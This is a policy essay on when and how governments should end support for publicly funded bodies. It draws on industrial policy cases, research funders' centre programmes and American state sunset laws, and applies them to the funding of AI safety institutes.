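Ravikumar and colleagues dealt with the same distinction by assuming that the benefit to outsiders stops growing once the industry reaches a certain output. Without this limit, they explain, the subsidies would continue even after the industry could compete. Their case for ending subsidies therefore depends on an assumption that fits a maker of electric cars better than a body that publishes safety research for anyone to use.

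Graduation makes sense only when the reasons for support are temporary. A unit that tests models against classified knowledge about nerve agents would always fail the Mill test, because it has no private customers to replace government funding, yet it could pass the Bastable test every year. If a government told such a unit to become self-supporting by 2031, its staff would be right not to believe it, because the government would have to either break its promise or lose something the country still needed. Most real institutions are supported for a mix of temporary and lasting reasons, so a single graduation date will be wrong for part of their work.

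A lasting reason to pay for the work doesn't commit the government to one particular body, though, so a threat to replace a centre is easier to believe than a threat to close it. In the earlier example, the government rescues the poor centre because it wants the finished work, worth 8. If a second team could take over and finish that work for 7, replacing the centre would cost only 1 more than rescuing it, and the managers would have to take the threat seriously.

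### The cost of being believed

If a government did convince everyone that it would end support, it could lose good work as well as bad. An institute certain to close after five years can't finish a three-year study that it starts after its second year. Anyone it hires at the start of the fifth year gets a one-year job. Staff with the best outside offers will tend to leave first, and many of those offers come from the companies whose models the institute tests. The institute could be much weaker by its final year, which would then look like a reason to let it close.

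An end date also affects who enters the field. Ederington and McCalman (2009), in *Infant Industry Protection and Industrial Dynamics*, criticized most models of temporary protection for including only one domestic firm, and built one in which firms can enter and leave. In their model, a fixed end date made the industry adopt new technology faster than permanent protection did, but made any given firm less likely ever to adopt it. The prospect of lower profits later kept some firms out and gave entrants less reason to pay for expensive improvements. A grant scheme with a fixed closing date might likewise lead a few evaluators to develop quickly, but fewer would ever invest in the most expensive kinds of testing.

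Dewatripont and Maskin raised the same objection to their own remedy. In an extended version of their model, good applicants can choose between quick work of moderate value and slow work of high value. Suppose each of the eight good centres could spend either 10 on quick research worth 15, a gain of 5, or 16 on slow research worth 26, a gain of 10. A government willing to pay for a second round would gain 80 on the good centres and lose 16 on the two poor ones, a net gain of 64. A strict government would get only quick research and gain 40.

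With five good centres and five poor ones, the strict government would do better, by 25 to 10. The break-even point in this example is about 62 per cent good centres. Few AI safety institutes exist, and most are only a few years old, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the share of good ones is above or below that point.

A strict government may never find out that its policy steers good centres away from longer projects. Good centres that expect support to end on schedule will choose quick work and finish on time, so only the poor ones will ask for extensions. A ministry reviewing its records would see that every request had come from a poor centre and conclude that it had been right to be strict.

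## What do industrial policy's failures and successes show about stopping?

Industrial policy, or government support for chosen industries, is much older than public funding for AI safety, and some of its programmes have already ended. Their history helps test the theory that governments find it hard to keep promises to end support. Falling oil prices ended one American programme, and the companies in another chose to give up public money. A commerce secretary tried to close a third. South Korea cut back its drive for heavy industry after its president was assassinated.

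### Closing dates that ignored the price of oil

In June 1980, after oil prices jumped twice in about six years, Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make substitutes for oil and gas from coal, shale and tar sands. *Public Law 96-294* (1980) set production goals of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It authorised about $20bn at first and allowed for up to $68bn more.

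The corporation's exit terms were far more detailed than those of the British and American AI safety institutes. It had to stop making awards at the end of September 1992 and close five years later. By September 1990 it had to submit a plan for disposing of every project and major asset it still held. To get funding beyond the first $20bn, it had to send Congress a strategy explaining how its role would be "ultimately terminated upon a date or event certain in the future". If either house did not approve the strategy within 90 days of taking it up, the strategy was rejected, so the default was to stop at $20bn.

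The production goal and the closing dates did not refer to the price of oil, which would largely decide whether anybody wanted the fuel. According to Time, some experts in 1980 expected imported oil to reach $60 a barrel by the end of the decade. Instead, prices began to soften in mid-1982, and companies abandoned their projects. *The Death of Synfuels*, by the energy specialist Hans Landsberg in Resources, reports that a single plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5bn to $4.5bn, and that nobody had built any of the ten needed to meet the 1987 goal.

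Congress cut the corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to close it by mid-April 1986, more than eleven years early. The founding law had barred the president from closing the corporation before September 1992, but a minimum lifespan of this kind restricts only the executive, and a later legislature can repeal it.

(The corporation apparently never produced a satisfactory strategy. A closing act of April 1986, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2016), gave it 60 days to report on the points the strategy should have covered. One of those points was how its role would end.)

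Landsberg thought abolishing the corporation could prove unwise, even though it ended spending that no longer seemed to make sense. He thought the founders should have aimed to learn how to make synthetic fuel cheaply and cleanly, and that the production target had distorted the effort from the start. While oil was expensive, the target pushed the corporation towards huge plants that used untested technology. When oil became cheap, the corporation had little left to justify it because Congress had told it to produce barrels, even though the knowledge might still have been useful decades later. The Department of Energy kept a research programme of about $50m a year, and Congress gave it $400m for three years of work on cleaner coal.

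Delay probably saved the government a lot of money. The corporation's new board had no quorum until October 1981. Resources' *Synfuels* suggested that the corporation's slowness may have been lucky, because taxpayers could have had to pay out on guarantees if several large plants had been built quickly.

The type of guarantee also mattered. The corporation promised the Cool Water project in California up to $120m in price support for its gas, but owed nothing unless the plant produced gas. The Department of Energy had guaranteed a $1.5bn loan for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, and when the owners withdrew in 1985, the department was left with an uncompetitive plant and no buyer. Similarly, a government that pays an evaluator for each completed test owes nothing if no tests are completed, while one that underwrites an evaluator's new building could be left with a building it cannot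 sell.

### What the chip makers' consortium added

In 1987, when American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese rivals, fourteen American firms formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing methods. The Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200m a year.

The government initially committed to fund SEMATECH for only five years. Before they were up, *Dram Scam* (1992), an attack on the programme in *Reason*, reported a push for five more. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, as the theory of the soft budget constraint would predict. But the next year SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) mentions reports of an implicit understanding from 1987 that the funding would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded. The funding outlasted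 the five-year limit in the legislation but roughly kept to the informal ten-year one.

Irwin and Klenow studied how the consortium affected its members' research spending. They considered two explanations of why firms might join. The first is that each firm neglects research its rivals could copy, and the consortium commits all of them to paying for it. Members' total spending should then rise, and there is a case for a subsidy. The second is that the firms were all doing much the same research separately, and the consortium lets them do it once and share the results. Spending should then fall, and Irwin and Klenow argued that this gives no case for a subsidy, because the firms already have a good reason to cooperate.

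The study used the accounts of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen founding members, to compare research spending as a share of sales inside and outside the consortium. It controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a fall in that share of between 1 and 1.8 percentage points. In 1991 the members in the sample spent 10.6 per cent of their $20.7bn in sales on research. The estimates implied that without SEMATECH they would have spent 12 per cent, or about $300m more.

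Irwin and Klenow's finding that the companies spent less on research doesn't show that the government's subsidy of about $100m a year lacked additionality, meaning effects that wouldn't have happened without the state's money. They measured the effect of belonging to the consortium, not the effect of the subsidy. To isolate the subsidy's effect, they would have needed to compare the consortium with a similar one that had no subsidy.

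Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* found other problems. They obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the published results. Two sets of estimates had been printed under each other's headings, and a reported fall of about 1 percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point, but a version that gave large firms more weight held up. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years, the results became very imprecise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably did reduce its members' research spending somewhat, but that this couldn't settle whether the subsidy was justified.

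They also showed that sharing research can increase total spending on it. Suppose two companies each need preliminary research costing 6 before they can start their own project, which costs 5 and earns 10. Separately, each would pay 11 to earn 10, so neither begins. If they split the cost of the preliminary research, each pays 8 to earn 10, and total research spending rises from zero to 16.

The best evidence about SEMATECH came from the end of its subsidy. The members kept it going and paid more than they had before, so many of them must have thought it worth the money. This evidence is slightly awkward for a government, because it suggests both that the consortium was valuable and that the companies might have paid for it themselves some years earlier. In 1987, though, they had never seen it work. The Defense Department would have learned more about additionality from a planned cut in the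 third or fourth year than it did from the regressions.

SEMATECH also changed once it no longer received public money. In 1988 it had turned away the Japanese company NEC because its aim was to strengthen American industry. By 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, and soon five of its thirteen corporate members were foreign companies. This may have been good for chip making, but a government that funds an organisation for national security reasons can't expect it to keep serving those reasons after the funding ends.

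### An end without a finding

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership helps small American manufacturers improve their productivity and adopt new technology. Its centres work under contracts with NIST, the agency that also houses CAISI. The 1988 law behind the programme limited each centre to six years of federal support, but Congress later removed the limit, so any centre that doubted it would be enforced was right.

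On 1 April 2025, the Trump administration withheld money from ten of the 51 Manufacturing Extension Partnership centres, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing* (2025). Their contracts had expired the day before. The other centres' contracts were due to expire in batches by March 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Face Uncertain Future as Trump Pulls Funding*. The administration could therefore have ended the whole network within a year by not renewing them.

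Manufacturers protested, and NIST reversed the decision within the month. IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now* reported that the ten centres would have money until the end of the year. On 10 October NIST's acting director wrote that the agency would end the programme after all because "it is not consistent with the Secretary's priorities" (quoted in Food Processing's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Next Year*). Eight weeks later, NIST's *MEP Center State Competition* (2025) invited bids to run centres in eight states on five-year awards. Two weeks after that, senators were still accusing NIST of withholding money that Congress had required it to spend. In a letter published by Senator Peters's office (2025), they warned that 65,000 manufacturers would lose services at the end of December.

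The programme survived, but *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a July 2026 summary from Senator Schiff's office of a bill to protect the programme, described "severe operational disruption".

Schiff's office credits the extension programme with an estimated $152bn in new sales and 1.7 million jobs retained since 1988. These figures come from a supporter and don't show how many of the firms would have found help elsewhere, but the department could have asked an outside reviewer to examine them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the programme obsolete, and NIST's letter relied on his priorities, which can't be refuted with evidence of good results. CAISI answers to the same secretary through the same agency. A statute and an appropriation would give it some protection, although the extension programme had both.

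### Korea, Turkey and the trouble with comparisons

Economists who think governments can discipline the industries they support usually cite South Korea. In 1973 its military government began pushing companies into steel, chemicals, machinery and other heavy industries. It offered them cheap credit and tax breaks in return for exports, and companies that failed to export risked losing this support.

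The South Korean government cut back its support for the chosen industries after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979, according to an earlier summary of the main study quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. No exit rule prompted the cutback. The industries' own results didn't prompt it either, which made it useful for researchers. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) used the start and end of the policy to compare the chosen industries with the rest. The chosen industries expanded and became more competitive, firms that bought their products also gained, and the benefits lasted after the support ended.

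On this evidence, the Korean industries passed Mill's test, since they managed without help. It is harder to say whether they passed Bastable's, because the gains would have to exceed the full cost of the cheap credit, including whatever other industries could have done with it. The comparison also doesn't show that the conditions caused their success, because the favoured industries got the loans and the pressure to export together.

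Turkey long served as the opposite example. Krueger and Tuncer (1982) reasoned in *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* that if protection helps young industries learn, those industries should get more output from the same inputs over time. They found no such rapid improvement in Turkey and concluded that protection hadn't been warranted there. Their result didn't rule out that the same industries would have grown quickly under better incentives.

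Twelve years later Harrison (1994), in a comment on the paper, reexamined the evidence and found that productivity had tended to grow faster in the more protected industries. That doesn't prove protection worked either, because productivity often rises in a boom and Turkish officials may have chosen to protect the industries with the best prospects. Any gain seems to have been short-lived, since Turkish productivity growth fell considerably during the 1960s and 1970s. These studies are weak support for the familiar lesson that Korea succeeded by threatening its companies while Turkey failed by indulging them, though the lesson may be correct.

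Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist sympathetic to industrial policy, once doubted that statistics could ever settle whether it works. His paper *Normalizing Industrial Policy* called the evidence uninformative because governments don't choose industries at random. If they back likely winners, their policies look better than they are, and if they rescue declining industries, the policies look worse. Newer studies address this by using cases like Korea's, where an outside event switched support on or off, and on the whole their results are more favorable to industrial policy than those of older studies. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026) now describes such policy as more replicable than previously thought. Most of this research measures whether support helped an industry grow, and very little examines whether the government stopped at the right time.

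### Rules for recognising a loser

Rodrik offers design principles for that second problem. He starts from the view that a government trying out new activities will back some failures, and that a government with no failures is too timid. It should therefore try to limit its losses from failures, which depends more on noticing them early than on picking winners.

Two of the principles deal with exit. The first is that officials should state at the outset what would count as success and failure. Otherwise, recipients can keep collecting money after poor results while officials keep claiming success. Officials should preferably measure productivity, not jobs or output. Where productivity is hard to measure, they can use outside audits, comparisons with similar industries in neighbouring countries, or exports. The second principle is that every project should have an automatic sunset clause.

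His other principles make these two easier to apply. A government should support particular activities, such as training or adapting a foreign technology, not whole sectors. Someone near the top of government should watch the agency closely and answer for the results. The agency should stay in regular contact with businesses, which know things it doesn't, without falling under their influence. It should also be able to drop old tasks and take on new ones.

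The American cases fit this advice only partly. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a sunset and a clear benchmark, but the benchmark was output. Congress extended SEMATECH's sunset, and the consortium still came off federal funding within ten years. Its members paid half its costs and could leave, which Rodrik's list doesn't require. Three left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing manufacturing processes towards giving cash to equipment suppliers.

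The principle about activities is probably the easiest to apply to an AI safety institute, while the principle about benchmarks is much harder. A government could set separate review dates for testing whether models give advice on chemical weapons, for research on safeguards and for training outside evaluators, because the reasons for funding them will last longer for some than for others.

### What could take the place of exports?

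Foreign customers judged the steel that Korean companies exported, and they had no interest in pleasing a ministry in Seoul. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation could not hide a fall in oil prices in its reports. A safety institute faces no similar market test, because its main product is a reduced chance of serious harm, which nobody buys or can see directly.

This is a real difference, but industrial planners had less help from markets than it suggests. A company can export at a loss if its government covers the loss. The American chip industry recovered after SEMATECH began, yet Irwin and Klenow warned against crediting the consortium, because the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition and demand had shifted towards microprocessors. The oil price showed that synthetic fuel was unprofitable in 1985, but not whether the research would be valuable in 2005.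 The great merit of market figures was that the body receiving the money didn't produce them, but they were much less useful as evidence of what the money had caused.

So a safety institute's funder should look first for measures that the institute doesn't control, even if they are imperfect. The number of flaws the institute finds is a bad measure, because a low count could mean that the models are safe or that the tests are poor, and the institute can raise the count by reporting trivial faults. It has less control over the number of recorded incidents, but that number depends on how many people use AI and how willing companies are to report trouble, and it leaves out accidents that the institute prevented.

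SEMATECH's test, whether the members keep paying, would be misleading for AI safety institutions. SEMATECH's members left because they thought they were getting too little from it, but an AI company might withdraw from voluntary testing because the tests had become too good at finding problems.

Insurance comes closer to a market price. An insurer that covers harm from AI loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has some reason to pay for good tests and ignore bad ones. If insurers charged less for models that had passed an institute's tests, that would be useful evidence that the tests are good. Premiums would still provide little evidence about a very large disaster, because no insurer could pay for it.

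A government could also create an outside measure by having an independent team hide known flaws in some models and give them to the institute, unlabeled and mixed with unaltered ones. If the institute caught eight of ten altered models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones, the funder would have evidence of its accuracy that an annual report could not provide. Running the same trial with private evaluators would show whether they could take over part of the work. The trial would have to change each year, or the institute would learn to look for the planted flaws. Even then, the trial would cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought of.

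Even a very good trial would measure the institute's skill, not whether the country still needed its work. Synthetic fuel had a market price, which helped show whether the country needed it. AI testing has no such price, so someone other than the institute should judge whether it is still needed.

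## How have research funders closed, weaned or redirected their centres?

Public research funders face much the same problem as the funder of a safety institute, because basic science has no market price either. Some of them combine expert reviews of a centre's quality with a time limit, after which funding ends even if the centre is good.

### Ten years and then graduation

In the United States, the NSF set up its first Engineering Research Centers in 1985. In each one, university departments work with companies on a large engineering problem, such as data storage or offshore structures. In 1986 the White House budget office asked for a limit on how long the NSF would support each centre. The limit, after which a centre is said to "graduate", was eleven years at first and ten for centres founded from 1998 onwards.

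The ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, a history of the programme, describes the review timetable. The NSF gave a new centre a five-year award and reviewed it in the third year. If the centre passed, the NSF extended the award, then reviewed it again in the sixth year to decide whether to fund it to the end of its term. Each review came two years before the funding ended. If a centre failed a review, the NSF cut its grant by a third in each of those two years, so that students weren't stranded mid-degree.

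Two of the first six centres failed in 1987, and eight of the 64 that operated up to 2014 failed one of their reviews. Five more had to repeat the sixth-year review a year later. The NSF could also warn a centre with a milder penalty, which a funder that can only renew or close centres cannot do. When one centre ignored the goals in its own proposal, the NSF paid only half of the next year's money until the centre changed its research plan, then paid the rest.

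Centre directors found the time limit less credible than the reviews. A centre near the end of its term could compete for a second award, and around 1990 most directors expected to win one, so very few were planning for the end of NSF funding. This is the kind of expectation Kornai described. In 1993, three of the four centres left from the 1985 group won new awards, which seemed to prove the directors right. But the NSF then asked centres applying again for a fresh vision, and every applicant from the 1986 group lost. Of the 13 eligible centres from the first four groups, ten applied and three won, and only one, at MIT, completed a second ten years.

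Later centres began planning earlier, partly because they had watched the others lose. The NSF also made them write a business plan. From 1994 it reduced the grant in the last two years, eventually setting each year's amount at 67 per cent of the previous year's. At that rate, a centre receiving $4m in its eighth year would get about $2.7m in its ninth and $1.8m in its tenth.

Congress had dropped the six-year limit on funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership's centres, but the NSF kept to its own time limit. It probably helped that new teams in newer fields were always applying for the same money, so the NSF could replace an old centre with a new one. A country with a single AI safety institute has no such competing applicants, and its ministers would find a promise to end funding much harder to keep.

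### Closing units that had passed their reviews

For decades, Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) established its units, specialised research groups based in universities, "for as long as needed" and reviewed them every five years. The largest received about £10m a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists fear funding threat to ‘stellar’ MRC research units* (2023).

An independent panel's review, commissioned by the MRC and published in 2020, led to a different system. The panel saw great strengths in the units and centres but thought they could work together more closely and respond faster to new health problems. In November 2022 the MRC opened a competition for Centres of Research Excellence, which would replace the units. Each new centre typically gets £3m a year for at most 14 years, with one review at the end of the sixth year. A unit could apply when its last five-year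 award ran out, but the MRC (2022) said it would judge units "on an equal basis with entirely new investments".

A unit could therefore close even if it had passed every review. The MRC stressed that the change "makes no judgement on the importance of any area of science". Its reasons were mostly about how it paid for research. It wanted fewer reviews, and grants that charities, companies and other public funders could easily add to. The MRC also argued that staff would be more secure on ordinary open-ended university contracts than in jobs that depended on a review every five years.

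Many scientists didn't feel more secure. John Walker, a Nobel laureate who ran one of the Cambridge units, called the change a disaster in Times Higher Education's *MRC unit closures a 'disaster' for curiosity-led research* (2025). He was particularly worried about gifted experimenters who don't want to lead a group, some of whom had stayed in the unit for 20 or 30 years. The new grants pay for at most 30 per cent of a lead scientist's time and two PhD students a year. Signatories of an open letter complained that the MRC had consulted no stakeholders before deciding, according to *Over 600 signatories, including two Nobel prize winners & Astronomer Royal* (2025), a statement from the university staff union UCU. All three units that had applied by then had been turned down, and one in Glasgow was about to close, with 80 jobs at risk.

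The MRC replied that applicants, not officials, choose the problem each new centre works on, and that curiosity-driven research from one existing unit would move into a new centre. The stronger defence is that a funder with a fixed budget needs to know whether somebody else would do more with a unit's money. A competition can show this, at least roughly, while the old five-yearly reviews each looked at a single unit and could establish only that it was good.

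The timing is harder to defend. The MRC makes at most two awards a year and had funded five new centres by May 2026, while Walker expected five or six units to disappear in Cambridge alone. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* reported that the leaders of three neuroscience programmes were leaving after the MRC withdrew their core support. Scientists losing their jobs accused the university of mishandling the process. The MRC had made the funding decision, but the university, as the employer, had to carry out the redundancies.

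The contract for the new centres is much more exact about how funding ends than anything the AI safety institutes have. Under terms that the MRC (2023) introduced with the scheme, a centre can't be extended beyond 14 years. A centre that fails its review gets up to two years to close in an orderly way, comprising the last year of its first term and up to twelve months more. But either side may also end the award at any time with six months' notice, without having to give a reason. The MRC would then honour the centre's outstanding contracts but not its staff costs. A centre that fails its review could therefore get four times as much notice as one that passes and later has its award ended under this clause.

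### Closing a whole programme

Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence programme, which began in 1989, linked researchers at different universities to work on a shared problem, such as ageing or children's brain development. It limited how long each network could receive money and required networks to compete for renewal within that limit.

On 6 December 2018 the government announced the end of the programme itself. Research Money's *Canada drops research networks and unveils new high risk fund* called this unexpected. Officials had been consulting since June on a new fund for risky, international research, so researchers expected the fund, but not that it would replace the networks. The Government of Canada's *Launch of the New Frontiers in Research Fund* (2018) explained that research had become faster and crossed more borders and disciplines. It also promised to draw on the networks'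 "rich experience", which suggests the government did not consider them a failure.

The programme wound down gradually. Five networks won the last renewal competition, and Networks of Centres of Excellence's *Last cohort of renewed funding for NCE Program networks* announced C$80.7m for them in total, with support until their grants ended. The programme's budget moved to the new fund over several years.

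But the new fund supported smaller, individual projects with grants of up to C$125,000, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. The last five networks had received about C$16m each on average. A network that was doing well in its first term couldn't win a second, because the government had cancelled the competition. The limit on each network's life was meant to make room for new networks, but it didn't prevent the government from ending support for networks altogether.

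A good record under its own exit terms may therefore not be enough for a safety institute. The terms would also have to cover the programme that funds it, or at least require the government to say what will happen to the work when the programme changes.

### An instruction from a minister

In 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council committed £100m in core money over five years to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The council is the institute's main public funder. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who had renamed the AI Safety Institute five months earlier, wrote to the Turing's chair. He wanted the institute to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and to have leaders suited to that focus. He also raised the possibility of reviewing its longer-term funding the following year. The chief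 executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September.

Kyle may have been right about the priorities. Elected ministers are entitled to decide that the country needs more defence research, and some of the institute's own staff had already complained about how its managers ran it. But his letter set out the conclusion first and mentioned the funding review afterwards, so the institute knew which answer would be safest. When the NSF reviewed a centre, by contrast, the centre knew the criteria beforehand, and outside experts visited before anyone decided about money.

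This makes any later review harder to interpret. If the minister says an institute should concentrate on defence and reviewers then agree, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence or the letter persuaded them. The five-year grant also gave less protection than its length suggested, since the threat to future funding came when the grant had several years left to run.

A minister who wants to change an institute's mission could announce the change as a policy decision, give the reasons and fund the new work separately. Parliament could then debate the policy, and a scientific review could assess only whether the institute does its work well.

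### What graduation does to the work

The NSF's centres offer the best evidence about what happens after support ends, because researchers followed up on them four times. SRI International, a research contractor, studied them in 1997 and 2000, and NSF staff ran a small survey in 2005. The fullest study, Williams and Lewis's *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (2010), surveyed the directors of all 33 centres that had graduated by then and received replies from 26.

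Of the 33 centres, 27 (82 per cent) still existed after graduation, though two of them were down to one or two professors. One of the other six, at MIT, had merged into its own successor. More than 70 per cent of the survivors had less money than before. The median budget was only about $2m, while a few very rich centres pulled the average up to about $6m. The NSF alone had once paid some centres more than $4m a year.

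The centres had used NSF money for work that nobody else wanted to pay for, and they cut much of that work first. About 60 per cent abolished the post of education director. Seventy per cent of those that answered involved fewer undergraduates, and half gave up their programmes to recruit women and minorities. Two-thirds had planned before graduation to drop their work with schools and similar outreach.

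Most centres told Williams and Lewis that they did more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on industry. SRI had found the same. Directors thought companies valued longer-term research but mostly wouldn't pay for it. SRI suggested in 2000 that strong industrial support could make it harder for a centre to keep its original character.

There is some evidence on the other side. Only a few centres reported doing less fundamental research across disciplines, and every centre that answered the 2005 survey still did some. A centre can of course add applied projects without giving up basic ones. But most of these centres had shrinking budgets, so it is hard to see how many of them could have done more of the first and as much of the second. The directors were describing their own centres in a study that the NSF had paid for, and they may have been reluctant to report that its main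 purpose had faded. (The NSF did try to encourage frankness by having a former executive director of one of the centres lead the study.)

None of the four studies compared graduated centres with similar ones that kept their NSF money. Some of the drift would probably have happened anyway, since 72 per cent of the surviving centres said their field or industry had changed since graduation. The claim that graduation pushes research towards paying customers is therefore fairly well supported, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

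The customers also weren't always companies. In 2005, seven of the eight centres that answered got most of their money from sources other than industry and their own university. Williams and Lewis found that the most successful centres had kept doing what they were already good at and had won large grants from federal agencies as well as companies. Five of the eight centres that struggled most had planned to become something else. This could mean that sticking to existing strengths works better, or only that centres in fashionable fields had less need to change.

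How centres fared after NSF support ended depended heavily on having a patron. The University of Maryland's centre secured $600,000 a year from the state legislature while it still had NSF support, and by 2005 its total income was $25m. The University of Colorado kept the royalties from its centre's inventions, and the centre closed. At another university, the director shut the centre down at graduation, the point when NSF support ended, but its industrial advisers asked the university to find a new director and reopen it. Even Maryland's centre was not fully secure. The ERC Association's *Life After NSF*, a guide for centres approaching graduation, describes a never-ending task of reminding the university what the centre was worth.

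Following customers' priorities was consistent with the NSF's aims, because the programme existed partly to help American industry. The same practice would do more harm to an organisation whose value lies in its independence from industry. An AI developer has good reason to pay for a test that helps it sell a model, such as one that checks whether a customer-service system leaks private data, but much less reason to pay for publishing a result that would put customers off.

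A hypothetical evaluator has an annual budget of £6m, of which £2.5m comes from the government and £3.5m from developers for tests they have ordered. It uses the government's money to publish its methods, follow up worrying results and test models whose developers won't pay. If that money stops, the evaluator may well survive with most of its staff, but the country will lose all the work that the developers hadn't chosen. A funder that counted survivors, as in the headline figure of 82 per cent, would still record a success.

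Grant conditions can protect a centre's independence for a while. The MRC doesn't let its new centres accept money from funders whose involvement would damage the centres' reputation for independent and impartial advice, and the universities that host them must consider whether a gift might even appear to compromise their objectivity. A government could put the same rule into an evaluator's grant. But a grant condition normally lasts only as long as the grant, so the rule would end when government funding did, just when the evaluator most needed new money.

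In 2000, SRI's report suggested that the NSF keep paying successful centres enough to support the research and infrastructure most at risk. The NSF refused. Its staff preferred to put the money into new fields, and its board wouldn't let a centre keep the NSF's name without its funding. That was sensible for an agency whose job is to start new work. A government that wants independent tests of AI models would have more reason to accept the suggestion, because it needs some of the work repeated every year.

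## Do sunset clauses close bodies that have outlived their use?

A research council can end a centre by declining to renew its grant, but ending a body that a legislature created usually takes a new law. Under a sunset clause, such a body closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. American states have put hundreds of agencies and boards under these clauses since 1976. Most have won renewal and some have closed, but the studies that count them rarely measure whether the right ones closed.

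### A fast start and many repeals

Before there were sunset laws, William O. Douglas, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed to President Roosevelt that the government abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, because the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" and then do nothing. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a history prepared for Congress, retells the story and traces the modern version of the idea to Colorado, where the state chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group, had grown frustrated with trying to reform the state's regulators.

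Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976. By the count in Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, three more states followed that year, 19 in 1977 and 13 over the next four years, bringing the total to 36. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have made Congress review most federal programmes at least once every ten years, but it never became law.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Richard Kearney, who surveyed the states' experience that year, found that the reviews took a lot of time and money, that interest groups lobbied hard and few ordinary citizens took part, and that fewer agencies closed than legislators had expected. He counted about 325 state bodies ended by January 1989, or less than one per state per year. An earlier survey by Common Cause had counted 271 by 1982. If the two surveys counted in the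 same way, most of the closures happened in the first few years.

Closing agencies under sunset laws didn't always shrink the government or lead states to keep the laws. Florida ended 90 agencies but created 104 new ones, and Illinois dropped its sunset process even though it had ended 50 bodies.

Apart from Illinois, the states that gave up had weak legislatures, with part-time members and few professional staff. Daniels also cites a 1981 analysis which found that states with less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt sunset laws. The legislatures least able to carry out the reviews were therefore the most likely to require them. South Carolina repealed its law in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Colorado had a better experience.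 March's *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (1982) describes five years of trial and error in which the process eventually became cost-effective.

Many states that repealed their sunset laws kept some kind of review. In a 2001 survey answered by 45 states, 16 had a working sunset process and 16 had dropped theirs or let it go inactive. Eight of the second group had replaced it with another form of legislative oversight. States have continued to end and create review processes since then. Florida abolished its sunset process in 2011, the same year that Nevada set up a subcommittee to review its boards and commissions.

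### How a review works in Texas

Texas has one of the more successful systems, and several proposals for a federal sunset law have copied it. The Texas legislature passed its law in 1977, and 134 entities are now scheduled for review, typically once every 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, runs the reviews with its own staff. Its *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps.

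Each agency first writes a self-evaluation report, with data on its performance and its own suggestions for change. For the current round, the commission posted these reports in September 2025. The commission's staff then examine the agency and take confidential comments from people who deal with it. The staff publish a report with recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing where the agency responds and anyone may testify. The commission votes on what to recommend at a second meeting.

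The commission will send its decisions to the legislature in February 2027. A bill to continue each agency then goes through the normal stages, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency ceases to exist, though it may continue business for up to a year.

The staff start by asking whether the state still needs the agency. The law also requires them to ask how much its work duplicates that of other agencies and whether it could protect the public in a less burdensome way. For boards that license occupations, they must consider whether private certification could do the same job. The agency's self-evaluation in Texas is only the first document in the review, and someone else checks it, unlike the self-evaluation in the American testbed bill.

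(Texas also reviews a few bodies that it can't abolish this way, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution. Someone watches the commission too, since the legislature came close to abolishing it in 1993.)

### What the Texas totals count

Since 1977 the commission has carried out 603 reviews. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent) and merged or transferred another 54 (9 per cent). In the other 507 or so cases the body continued, often with changes.

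Abolitions and mergers are hard to tell apart. In 2001 the Texas sunset commission reported 44 bodies abolished and 11 consolidated. By 2017 the totals were 38 abolished and 46 consolidated, according to *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017). A running total of abolished agencies can't go down, so the commission had probably reclassified some abolitions as mergers.

The most prominent recent abolition, that of the Texas Lottery Commission, was partly a transfer of its work to another agency. Reviewers found that the commission had been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued it, so it ceased to exist on 1 September. But a separate law had moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, with a new end date in 2029.

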